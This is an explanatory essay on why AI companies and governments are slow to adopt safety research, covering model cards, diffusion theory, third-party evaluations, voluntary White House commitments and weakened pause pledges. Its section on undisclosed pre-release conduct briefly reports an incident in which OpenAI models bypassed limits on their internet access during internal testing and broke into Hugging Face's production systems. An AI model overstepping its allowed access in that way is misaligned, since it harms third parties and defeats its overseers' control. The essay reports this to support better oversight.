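# Why Companies and Governments Are Slow to Adopt AI Safety Research

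## What does it mean to adopt a safety measure?

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how people can prevent it. Much of this work leads to proposals for safety measures, which are methods, tests, safeguards, procedures or rules intended to reduce harm from a technology. Examples include a test to run before releasing a model, a filter that blocks dangerous requests, a document to publish, and a rule for when to stop. Whether a measure reduces harm depends mostly on people other than the researchers, who work for governments or for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind). These people adopt some measures late and never adopt others. The adoption gap is the difference between the measures shown by research to be usable and those in use. The adoption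 lag is the time between a measure being ready and being widely used.

Strictly, adopting a safety measure means only deciding to use it. Health researchers have studied how new practices are taken up for longer than AI researchers have, and they separate this decision from what follows it. *Ten years of implementation outcomes research* sets out eight outcomes that Proctor and colleagues listed in 2011 for tracking a clinic's use of a new treatment. Adoption is the intention or initial decision to use the treatment. Fidelity is how closely people carry it out as its designers intended. Penetration is the number of people who receive it divided by the number who could, and sustainability is whether it lasts. Implementation here means all the later work of putting an adopted measure into operation as designed and keeping it going.

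The distinction matters in AI because outsiders usually see only the decision. Suppose a company promises to test every model for dangerous abilities and then tests half of them. It has adopted the measure, but penetration is only 50%. If the testers get two days where the method calls for two weeks, fidelity is also low, and outsiders couldn't learn of either problem from the press release.

### The model card, from paper to statute

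A safety measure can pass through five stages: a published idea, a working prototype, use in one product, common practice, and a legal requirement. The order is a simplification. *Nursing innovation* reports that a 2004 synthesis of 13 research traditions by Greenhalgh and colleagues found that organisations adopt new practices in a back-and-forth way, often out of sequence. The model card, a short document on a model's uses and limits, did go through all five stages in order.

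*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, October 2018) proposed the model card, a document of one to two pages describing a model. Eight of the paper's nine authors had Google addresses. They were responding to commercial face-recognition systems that made far more errors on darker-skinned women, which came out only after the systems were on the market. A card would have nine sections, from who built the model to ethical considerations. Its core was a set of test results broken down by group (age, sex, skin type) and by combinations of groups.

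The paper also contained two prototype cards. One described a smile detector and showed that its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for anyone else. The other described a classifier that rates how toxic a comment is. The classifier's first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the card showed those results beside version five's better ones.

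Model cards took another thirteen months to reach a product. Google Cloud introduced them for the face-detection and object-detection features of its image-analysis service and credited the paper; SiliconANGLE (2019) reported the launch on 21 November 2019. It is hard to imagine a shorter route, since the inventors worked for the company that adopted them.

Model cards needed tools to spread more widely, because writing them is a chore. Shukla (2020), writing for Google in *Using Model Card Toolkit for TF Model Transparency*, acknowledged this and presented free software to help developers compile the information. Hugging Face, a leading public library of downloadable AI models, followed with a template, an annotated version of it and a card-writing tool for people who do not program, all described in *Model Card Guidebook* (Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell, 2022). Mitchell was also the first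 author of the 2018 paper, so the idea reached Hugging Face partly through her. The guidebook also lists cards for OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3.

How common model cards were depends on whether one counts models or downloads. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face as of October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, about 43%, had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The use of model cards and similar documents seems to have grown since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on how companies handle the fairness, transparency and safety of their AI products, cites several studies that report an increase.

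Model documentation became a legal requirement in 2025, almost seven years after the paper that proposed model cards. The European Union's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to document them, and companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice commit to keeping that documentation up to date, according to the summary at artificialintelligenceact.eu. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) explains that the duties began on 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones. California enacted its own law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model, and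 may do so inside a model card.

### What got lost on the way

The document that California accepts differs from the one Mitchell and colleagues proposed. The statute requires intended uses, restrictions, languages and, from large developers, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. It does not require results by age, sex or skin type, which were the point of the original. Many developers now publish a "system card" instead, which covers the whole product. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) traces this approach to Meta's reasoning that risk arises from the interaction of data, model and product. Length has changed too. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of 28 cards from nine AI developers, puts the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. Adopters routinely adapt an innovation to their own needs, as University of Wisconsin Extension cautions in its summary of the theory, and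 some of this adaptation was sensible because a general-purpose chatbot poses dangers that a smile detector does not. Still, companies have more clearly adopted the name "model card" than the content originally proposed.

Developers have adopted model cards more consistently than they have filled them in. Of the cards that Liang and colleagues read, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% on evaluation. Developers filled in what they already knew and skipped what might put users off. The pattern persisted three years later. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that more than 90% covered the model's architecture, while about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 different headings. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compared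 cards with ethics guidelines and found that the guidelines often discuss trade-offs, such as accuracy against fairness, but the cards never do.

Google was the first company to adopt model cards, but in late March 2025 it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without one. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke public commitments Google had made to the White House in 2023 and at an international summit. Those commitments were voluntary and carried no legal penalty. Google later published a six-page card, which Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged was "inaccurate". A longer report seems to have appeared only in late June, according to Fortune (2025). Google had not abandoned model cards, but it failed to produce one on time for an important release.

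Companies can also drop a measure after adopting it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, and the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. That drop overstates the change because the 2025 index used new indicators and added new companies. But some disclosures did stop. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

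A company can also keep up a safety practice in form but not in substance. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes "symbolic compliance", in which staff produce paperwork to satisfy a rule without changing how they work, and argues that large amounts of irrelevant and wrong documentation can be worse than none. Mitchell and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2018, when they wrote that a model card is only as useful as its author is honest and recommended outside audits alongside it.

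### Rogers and the spread of new ideas

The standard theory of why some practices spread comes from *Diffusion of Innovations*, published in 1962 by the sociologist Everett Rogers. Rogers drew on more than 500 earlier studies, many of them about farmers. The classic one, from 1943, tracked the adoption of hybrid corn in Iowa. The seed took over ten years to spread, and most farmers at first planted it on only part of their land.

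The share of people who have adopted an innovation usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. A few people try it, many copy them, and growth slows as fewer people are left to adopt it. The simplest equation for such a curve is dF/dt = rF(1 − F), where F is the share who have adopted so far and r sets the speed. Growth is slow when F is near zero, because there is hardly anyone to copy, and fastest when F is one half. The curve fits thousands of farmers better than it fits frontier developers, because there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers and a single company's decision can move F by several percentage points in a day.

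Rogers attributed differences in speed largely to five attributes of the innovation, as potential adopters see it:

- **Relative advantage:** how much better it seems than what it replaces, in money, convenience or effectiveness.
- **Compatibility:** how well it fits the adopter's habits, values and needs.
- **Complexity:** how hard it is to understand and use. This is the only one of the five that slows adoption as it rises.
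- **Trialability:** whether people can test it on a small scale first.
- **Observability:** whether they can see the results, their own or a neighbour's.

Researchers have traditionally treated relative advantage as the strongest predictor of adoption, according to *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations*, a study of solar panels in Finland. Perceived advantage is what matters, whatever objective measurements show, as *Fitting Health Financing Reforms to Context* notes in applying the theory to Uganda's health system. But a review quoted in *RAMESES publication standards* concluded that attributes such as relative advantage predict adoption without guaranteeing it. The review also found no good evidence for another popular idea in the literature, that certain personality types adopt early.

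### Why prevention spreads slowly

Safety measures are preventive innovations, which people adopt now to avoid an uncertain harm later. Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, attributed the slow adoption of such innovations partly to their delayed rewards. *Healthy Food as a New Technology* adds that the reward may never come, because the harm might not have happened even without the measure. A farmer who plants better corn sees a better harvest in the autumn, but a homeowner who buys flood insurance, one of the examples in *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010), may never have a flood.

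Rogers's best-known example of failed adoption involved a preventive measure. In the Peruvian village of Los Molinos, health workers spent two years trying to persuade families to boil their drinking water, with little success. The villagers did not connect dirty water with disease, so they saw no advantage in boiling it. Local custom also held that boiled water was for the sick, and a healthy person who drank it would look odd. Boiling water worked, but it scored badly on relative advantage and compatibility.

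Bertrand (2004), in *Diffusion of Innovations and HIV/AIDS*, assessed HIV prevention on the same attributes, which can also be used to assess AI safeguards. A typical safeguard is a filter, which is a second, smaller model that reads each request to a chatbot and blocks those that look like attempts to build a weapon. The ratings below are rough judgements that compare the filter with the model card.

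| Attribute | Filter on dangerous requests | Model card |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | Low for the company: it pays for the computing and annoys some honest customers, while most of the benefit goes to strangers | Low to moderate: some gain in users, some risk of exposing secrets |
| Compatibility | Moderate: firms already moderate content, but a filter can delay a launch | Moderate: researchers are used to publishing, lawyers less so |
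| Complexity | High: specialists must build it, tune it and keep up with attackers | Low for a small model, high for a frontier one |
| Trialability | High: engineers can run it on a slice of traffic | High: Google began with two features |
| Observability | Low for the benefit, high for the errors | High for the card's existence, low for its honesty |

The filter's worst problem, shown in the last row, is that its mistakes are easier to see than its successes. If it wrongly blocks a chemistry student, someone has to handle the student's complaint, but if it stops a real attacker, nothing happens, and nobody can be sure that the attacker would have succeeded. Managers therefore have a running record of the safety cost (what a safeguard takes from its user in money, speed, performance or customers, which AI researchers often call the "alignment tax") and almost no record of the benefit. A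 company that prevents a catastrophe also receives only a small part of the benefit, because most of it goes to people outside the company.

Model cards were easier to adopt for several reasons. Liang and colleagues had a Hugging Face employee write detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, which took about 40 minutes each. They compared the models' downloads over the three weeks before and after with those of similar models left alone, and found a moderate increase. Most safeguards lack even a small, prompt reward like this. Anyone can also check whether a card exists, but few people check whether its limitations section is any good. The cards spread while their limitations sections mostly stayed empty, which is roughly what the theory would predict. One case cannot prove the theory, and the free tools surely helped the cards spread.

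### Five explanations, and a caution

Rogers's attributes describe the measure but do not explain how decision-makers respond to it. There are five main explanations for why they hold back. The first is incentives, since safeguards cost money and a company that pays for them may lose ground to a rival that does not. The second is organisation, since the staff who would apply the research may lack the time, the authority or a manager who cares. The third is credentials and channels. Decision-makers may ignore a good proposal because of who made it, or because it never reached them. Model cards did not face this obstacle at Google, which may be why they were adopted so quickly there. The fourth is readiness, since researchers' methods may work in a paper and fail in a product. The fifth is how governments use evidence, since officials may be slow to find it, weigh it or turn it into rules.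 All five could be true at once, but they call for different remedies, since subsidising a safeguard does little good if the safeguard does not work.

Some unused proposals do not work, and others cost more than they save, so not every unused proposal is a failure. If a company tries a filter and drops it because it turns away paying customers and stops hardly any attackers, the company has used the research properly. The adoption gap therefore covers only measures that research has shown to be usable. Counting every neglected paper as a missed safeguard would greatly exaggerate the gap by including many ideas that deserved neglect.

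## How often do AI companies act on safety findings?

There is no agreed list of usable AI safety measures, so nobody can say what fraction of them companies use. Researchers have instead tracked how often companies respond publicly when outsiders find something dangerous in a model, how many safety promises companies can show they kept, and which promises they have since weakened. Companies mostly do poorly on these measures. But the results rest almost entirely on what companies choose to publish, so readers can easily overestimate or underestimate how often companies act on safety findings.

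### Dangers found by outsiders

The most direct count is in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published in November 2026. They studied third-party evaluations, which are tests of an AI model by someone other than its developer. They identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026.

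Most of these findings did not qualify for the main count. Casper and colleagues kept a finding only if it was adverse, came from actual testing, and concerned a model or developer they could identify. It also had to describe something that might be a credible hazard under developers' safety frameworks, which are published policies that state which dangerous capabilities companies test for and which safeguards they then apply. These criteria left 211 findings. A report that a named model had given a tester usable help with a pathogen would presumably qualify. A general warning that people can use prompts to get around chatbots' safeguards would not, because no particular company would be responsible for responding to it. Using the developers' frameworks made sense because companies can't easily dismiss a hazard that their industry's own policies list.

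Of the 211 findings, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For 154 of those 179 (86%), they found no public record of a specific and proportionate response from the company. They documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

The 86% figure depends heavily on what counts as a response. The company had to make a specific change, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. It also had to document the change publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. Suppose a government institute shows that a model will help plan a cyberattack, and the company adds a filter to prevent this. If the company doesn't disclose the filter, or credits its own engineers instead of the institute, the finding still counts as unanswered.

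Companies acted on at least 14% of these findings (25 of 179), but the true rate depends on how many fixes they made silently. If *s* is the share of the 154 unanswered findings that companies silently fixed, the true rate is (25 + 154*s*) / 179. If they silently fixed half of them, the rate would be 57%. For the rate to reach 90%, they would have to have silently fixed 88% of them.

Nobody outside the companies knows how often they fix a problem without saying so. Announcing a fix admits a fault, and describing a safeguard in detail can help attackers get round it. But companies also like to advertise safety work, and their long system cards have room to credit whoever found the problem. Silent fixes are probably common, but they are unlikely to account for nearly all the findings that received no public response.

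Doing nothing may also have been reasonable in some of the 154 cases. An outside test can be wrong, or the company may be about to retire the model tested. Companies also had at most about three months to respond to the latest reports in the sample, which date from August 2026, because the study came out that November.

The sample is also limited because companies have a large say in what outsiders find. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. A count of published reports would miss damaging results that companies kept confidential, which could make companies look better than they are. Secrecy can also hide good behaviour. OpenAI says it brings in outside experts to test its models for dangers such as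 help with biological weapons, and to review its own testing methods. If such a tester finds a fault and the company repairs it before launch, there may be no public record of the finding or the repair.

Most safety findings probably come from inside the companies. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards and classed 68% as internal. Outside testing was limited, the same few evaluators appeared repeatedly, and developers sometimes funded the groups that tested their models. Companies may well act more readily on warnings from their own staff than on those from outsiders, but the Belfer Center figures don't show whether this is true because they cover only outsiders.

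### Promises made to the White House

Another way to measure adoption is to look at companies' promises, since many are promises to use a particular safety measure. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies agreed, among other things, to red-team their models (have people attack a system to find its faults), protect unreleased models from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish what their models can and can't do safely. The White House did not set up a way to check whether they kept these commitments.

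In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, and scored all 16 companies on every one. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two of the researchers assigned each score separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

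The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Scores also varied widely between promises.

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report uses its models are not suited to | 15 |
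| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Red-team for every risk the commitment names | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety team | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it also had a commercial reason to publicize. Every company got the point for joining a forum because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Most of the promises near the bottom of the table require a company to make internal changes or share information it would rather keep private.

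Of all the commitments, companies scored lowest on the one about model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and the best (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) met two of the three indicators. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. Only the lower figure fits the company scores they describe, because three companies at two-thirds, two at one-third and eleven at zero average 16.7%.

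A score of zero is also weaker evidence of a company's conduct on security than in any other area. Companies have good reason to keep secret how they protect their model weights, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, they never promised to publish evidence of what they did. A zero could mean that a company's security is poor or that it sensibly chose not to describe it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators by publishing something, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. Some of the zeros may also matter little, because several signatories mostly don't develop models and have few weights to protect.

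A yes-or-no score can also be too generous. Companies averaged 92% on the commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images as such, the highest average of the eight commitments. But half of the 16 companies made no audio or image models, and many of these got full marks even though the commitment did not apply to them. The companies that did make such models averaged 84%. That is still high, which suggests that companies widely adopt some measures when there is an industry standard to follow, as there was here.

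The researchers credited constructive steps when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, even though the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study therefore measures something close to adoption and provides little evidence about fidelity.

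The two scorers agreed on 75.6% of their first judgements, which the researchers call substantial. But two people guessing at random would have agreed roughly half the time, since about half of all the points went to "yes". The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments themselves. "Advancing privacy" and "protecting children" are hard to score because it is unclear what would break them.

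Even clear evidence that a company kept a promise doesn't show that the promise changed what it did. The seven companies that signed the White House commitments first scored 69% on average, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so the head start can't explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, companies earned some of the high scores for things they were already doing, or would have done without the White House.

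The scores are also dated. Google's 77% reflects documents from before March 2025, when the company launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. For an earlier article, published a year after the first signings, an MIT Technology Review reporter asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the answers showed progress on red-teaming and watermarking but much less on sharing information and on reporting by outsiders. The article did not rely only on what companies had already published, and its results broadly match the scores, so the low scores are less likely to come only from companies forgetting to publish.

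### Promises taken back

A company can also keep a promise for a while and then change it. In July 2026, WBUR's public radio story *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covered the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the fourth edition of a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology.

The institute assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and whistleblower protection. Its staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five returned. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

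The retreat in the headline mainly concerns some companies' pledges to pause if a model came close to a specified level of danger, whatever their competitors did. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided such pledges. Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause on its own with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on its competitors. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

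Only five of the nine companies had published a safety framework, and four of those five weakened the most demanding part of theirs. The fifth, xAI, had less to weaken, since the reviewers found no procedure linking its danger thresholds to its decisions about release.

Public documents are good evidence for this finding, and better than they are for the others, because pledges are themselves public and anyone can compare the old version with the new one. The comparison shows what a company is now willing to promise, but not what it would do at the threshold. A company might still pause after deleting its pledge, or might not pause despite keeping it.

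During the same period, these companies also published fuller frameworks, with more detail on which risks they consider and how. The institute itself notes that legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union were approaching, so the companies may have been preparing for those rather than responding to critics. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the institute's survey was already influencing discussions inside companies (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). As evidence, he said that more than half of them now fill it in, which shows that they care about the grade but not that they changed any safeguard because of it.

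The grades deserve more caution than the finding about pledges. Axios points out that the institute has long argued for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its worries. The reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their models openly and leave customers to add the safety controls that suit them. This objection is fair for some indicators, but it does little to explain why Mistral has not published a safety framework.

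The index's counts are more useful than its grades for judging adoption. None of the nine companies ran a human uplift trial, which compares how well people with and without access to a model do at a dangerous task, on the flagship model the institute examined. Only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy. Safety frameworks are more common, but companies are behind schedule in publishing them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports that 16 companies promised in May 2024 to publish a framework and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one.

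### What companies don't publish

The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey took the top five places in its ranking. Companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to talk about it. But the scores depend partly on disclosure, since answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators and nine others concern sharing information. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that merely discloses little. Wang and colleagues have the same difficulty, as do Casper and colleagues.

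A company that acts on safety findings without saying so publicly can look careless. The opposite error, which gets less attention, is to credit a company for a safeguard that it runs badly or hardly at all. The institute says it has to assume that official company reports are truthful because it cannot check them, and Wang and colleagues likewise gave points for what companies wrote about themselves. Correcting for unreported good behaviour would raise the estimates and correcting for empty claims would lower them, but there is no good estimate of the size of either correction. We therefore cannot assume, as defenders of the companies might, that companies act on safety findings more often than the public record suggests.

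Some of the most important conduct is never publicly documented because it happens before a model is released. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that outside testers have mostly worked through external interfaces, so they see little of a developer's internal systems and practices. The paper's main example is an incident in which OpenAI models bypassed limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Testing the finished product shortly before launch would come too late to prevent that. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. OpenAI was the only company criticised for this timing because no other company disclosed when its outside testing took place relative to internal use.

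Independent evaluators have begun to work inside AI companies, with access to staff and internal documents. METR carried out the first such assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. An evaluator with this access could in principle trace a reported finding to the engineer who fixed the problem or the meeting where someone decided not to fix it.

Newer promises may also be easier to check than those of 2023. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on independent audits and internal controls at the end of September 2026. On 6 December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The 2023 commitments had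 no such deadline. In January anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is, but learning what the auditors found and what the companies did about it will again depend on what they publish.

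## How long does research take to reach practice?

Even a company that intends to act on every safety finding needs time, so slow adoption is a sign of trouble only if it takes longer than normal. In medicine, people usually put the normal delay at 17 years. In *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?* (2025), Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti examined 135 articles from 2024 and early 2025 that cited the source of this figure, and found that 77 repeated it. The figure is less reliable than its wide use suggests, and there is no equivalent for AI.

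### Where the 17 years come from

The estimate that research evidence takes an average of 17 years to reach clinical practice comes from Balas and Boren's *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (2000). The US Institute of Medicine's *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001) cited it for a lag of "about 15 to 20 years".

Balas and Boren got their total by adding up stages. For nine procedures, including flu vaccination, mammography and foot care for people with diabetes, they found the year of the landmark trial and the share of patients who later received the procedure. Dividing the share by the years elapsed gave an average rise of 3.2 percentage points a year. At that pace, use takes 50 / 3.2 = 15.6 years to rise from zero to 50%. Earlier studies suggested that evidence takes at least 6.3 years to reach reviews and textbooks, so Balas and Boren subtracted this and assigned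 the other 9.3 years to the step from textbook to patient. The rest of their total, about a year and a half, is the time between a paper's submission and its publication.

Adoption rates varied widely around the average. Use of cholesterol screening rose by about six percentage points a year and use of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks by about one, so by the same arithmetic screening would reach half of patients in under nine years and the drugs in about 45. The calculation also assumes that use rises in a straight line, but adoption usually follows an S-curve. Balas and Boren acknowledged that the 50% threshold is arbitrary.

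### What the clock measures

*The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on delays in health research and found that hardly any two measured the same thing. Starting points included ethics committee approval, journal publication and the first synthesis of the drug. End points included publication, clinical guidelines and approval for sale. Only Balas and Boren measured the delay until the evidence was used in practice. Delays also varied widely around the averages. The research behind one set of British guidelines was between 0 and 49 years old, with a median of 8.

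Two other teams also arrived at 17 years, but Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, point out that the three estimates cover different, though overlapping, parts of the process. One came from tracing advances in newborn care back through four generations of papers, and another covered the route from drug discovery to market. Morris and colleagues suspect that the estimates agree partly because records are hard to trace back any further.

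Morris and colleagues also object that Balas and Boren used the bottom of a 6-to-13-year range for the wait for expert recommendations. They calculate that using the full range gives a total of 17 to 23 years. This correction seems too large. Balas and Boren got their 9.3 years for the last stage by subtracting 6.3 years from 15.6, so a longer wait for textbooks would shorten the last stage by the same amount without changing the total. The weak part of their calculation is the 15.6 years, which is a straight-line estimate based on nine procedures.

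Later estimates are similar. Khan and colleagues followed five cancer-control practices and found delays of 13 to 21 years between publication and implementation, with an average of 15. Their results appear in *So what?*, an article on the impact of implementation research. *Estimating the returns to United Kingdom publicly funded musculoskeletal disease research* (2018) arrived at 16 years, but it too added separate figures together. Papers cited in guidelines were 9 years old on average, and the other 7 years were estimates for the stages before and after. In *Does It Really Take 17 Years for Clinical Trial Results to Reach Clinical Practice?*, Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues (2026) plan to measure the delay again, using 159 articles on anaemia drugs for kidney patients. They will measure only as far as the guideline, so they will miss the slow stage after it, which Balas and Boren tried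 to capture.

Fifteen years is therefore a fair rough estimate of the time from publication to wide use for medical practices that eventually caught on. The average excludes practices that never caught on, because they have no delay to measure.

Longer delays reduce the benefits of research. Morris and colleagues cite an estimate that British heart research yields a yearly return in better health of 13% if the lag is 10 years and 6% if it is 25. But some of that time is spent finding out whether a treatment is safe and effective. Doctors gave heart-attack patients preventive lidocaine for 25 years with no evidence that it helped, and Thomson and colleagues mention the rush to ivermectin during the COVID-19 pandemic. Doctors may also have good reasons to wait. *Surgical implementation gap*, a study of how surgeons in England responded to trials, found that they and their professional bodies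 considered the results and often had plausible reasons for not following a single trial.

### Responsible AI in patents and code

Nobody has measured how long an AI safety paper takes to reach half of AI companies. The closest substitute is *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2024), which covers responsible AI, the industry's broad term for work on topics such as fairness, privacy and safety. It reports how many of these papers turned up in US patents or in code repositories (sites where programmers share software), and how long that took.

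The researchers started with about 175,000 papers from 2015 to 2022, many of them from leading computer science conferences. They took keywords from the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dropped those that were too general, such as "accuracy" and "robustness", and added others on sustainability and governance. A language model converted the 25 final keywords and every abstract into lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. The researchers kept the 1% of papers most similar to the keywords, which left 1,747. The total therefore reflects the cut-off and is a poor measure of how much responsible AI research exists. Almost two thirds of the papers are about fairness and privacy, and the rest are about accountability, explainability and sustainability, so the sample is a poor guide to research on catastrophic risks.

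Patents cited 97 of the 1,747 papers, or 5.6%, ranging from 2.8% of accountability papers to 7.8% of sustainability papers. Repositories cited 860, or 49%. The average delay was about one year for repositories. For patents, it was "up to" eight years according to the study's abstract and "more than" eight years according to its results.

The repository figures make the field look better than it is. Septiandri and colleagues had added nearly 58,000 papers to their initial pool because those papers had public code. The typical paper with code also had only one repository, presumably its own authors', and the study measured the time until somebody first starred or copied it. Researchers therefore take roughly one year to share their code and get noticed. A company might not use the code for years afterwards, or at all.

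The eight-year figure for patents is no more reliable. Most papers had no patent citation by the end of 2022, so the researchers used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for incomplete waiting times. It calculates the probability that a paper is still uncited after time *t* by multiplying (1 − *d*/*n*) across every earlier point at which a citation occurred, where *d* is the number of papers first cited at that point and *n* is the number still uncited and under observation. If patents cite 2 of 100 papers in the first year and 3 of the remaining 98 in the second, the probability is 0.98 × 0.969, or 95%. The method handles missing data well, but it can't measure waits longer than the observation period. The oldest papers were about eight years old, so the average wait observed could not exceed eight years. Part of the wait is also administrative, since a US patent typically takes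 24 to 30 months from filing to grant.

Septiandri and colleagues say that responsible AI papers reach patents and code repositories less often than papers in computer vision (16.9%) or language processing (18.7%). According to the paper's text, these percentages cover patents and repositories together. If so, the claim conflicts with the paper's own table, in which about half of the responsible AI papers reached one or the other.

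### Why a patent citation is weak evidence

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, but the owner does not have to use it either. A patent may also cite a paper only as background. *Translation Readiness Index* (2026) distinguishes such patents from those that protect the same invention as the paper, a much closer link. Septiandri and colleagues considered sorting citations by purpose but gave up because they could not do it reliably.

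Patents also miss much of the research that companies use. Roach and Cohen (2012), in *Lens or Prism?*, compared patents with surveys of company laboratories and found that citations leave out knowledge that passes privately or through contracts. Firms' strategies for patenting and citing distort the count further. The problem is probably worse for safety measures, because many are procedures that nobody would patent. For example, Google could add model cards to its products without filing a patent.

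More recent work has the same limits. Zhang (2025), in *Internal and External Impacts of Natural Language Processing Papers*, matched about 21,000 papers on language technology from 1979 to 2024 with the patents and policy documents that cite them. Of 25 topics, "ethics, bias and fairness" averaged the fewest citations per paper in patents and the most in policy documents. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024) also found that industry patents rarely cite responsible AI research. Policy writers seem to use this work much more readily than inventors do, though a citation in a think tank's report does not mean that a product has changed. Zhang could not study delays, because some of the data lacked citation dates.

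### Two ideas that spread quickly

Some AI safety ideas have reached companies much faster than patents would suggest. Training from human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research. In June 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which addressed goals that people can recognise but cannot write as a formula. In their method, a person watches two clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model learns to give each clip a score *r*, so that the probability of the person preferring clip A to clip B is e^(*r*_A) / (e^(*r*_A) + e^(*r*_B)). The system then practises to raise its score. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 of these comparisons.

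OpenAI researchers tried the method on language models in 2019. In January 2022, four years and seven months after the original paper, the company made its InstructGPT models, which were trained this way, the default in its paid service for developers. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, Anthropic's Claude in March 2023 and the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 that July. Within about six years of the original paper, most of the leading chatbots used the method.

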